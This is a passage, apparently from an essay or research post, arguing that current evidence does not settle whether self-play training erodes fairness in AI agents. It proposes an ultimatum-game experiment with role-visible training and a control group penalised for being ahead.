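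The results don't confirm the argument either. A model that shares after learning from people shows that an agent can observe its role and still be fair, which the argument allows if the agent's goals include fairness. It doesn't show how the same model would behave after long self-play for its own return. A direct test would start with a model that splits evenly, train it in both roles of a one-shot ultimatum game with the role visible, and track its offers and thresholds separately. A control group could receive the same training with a penalty for being ahead, with β below ½ in some runs and above ½ in others. The haggling experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues comes closest to the first half of this test.
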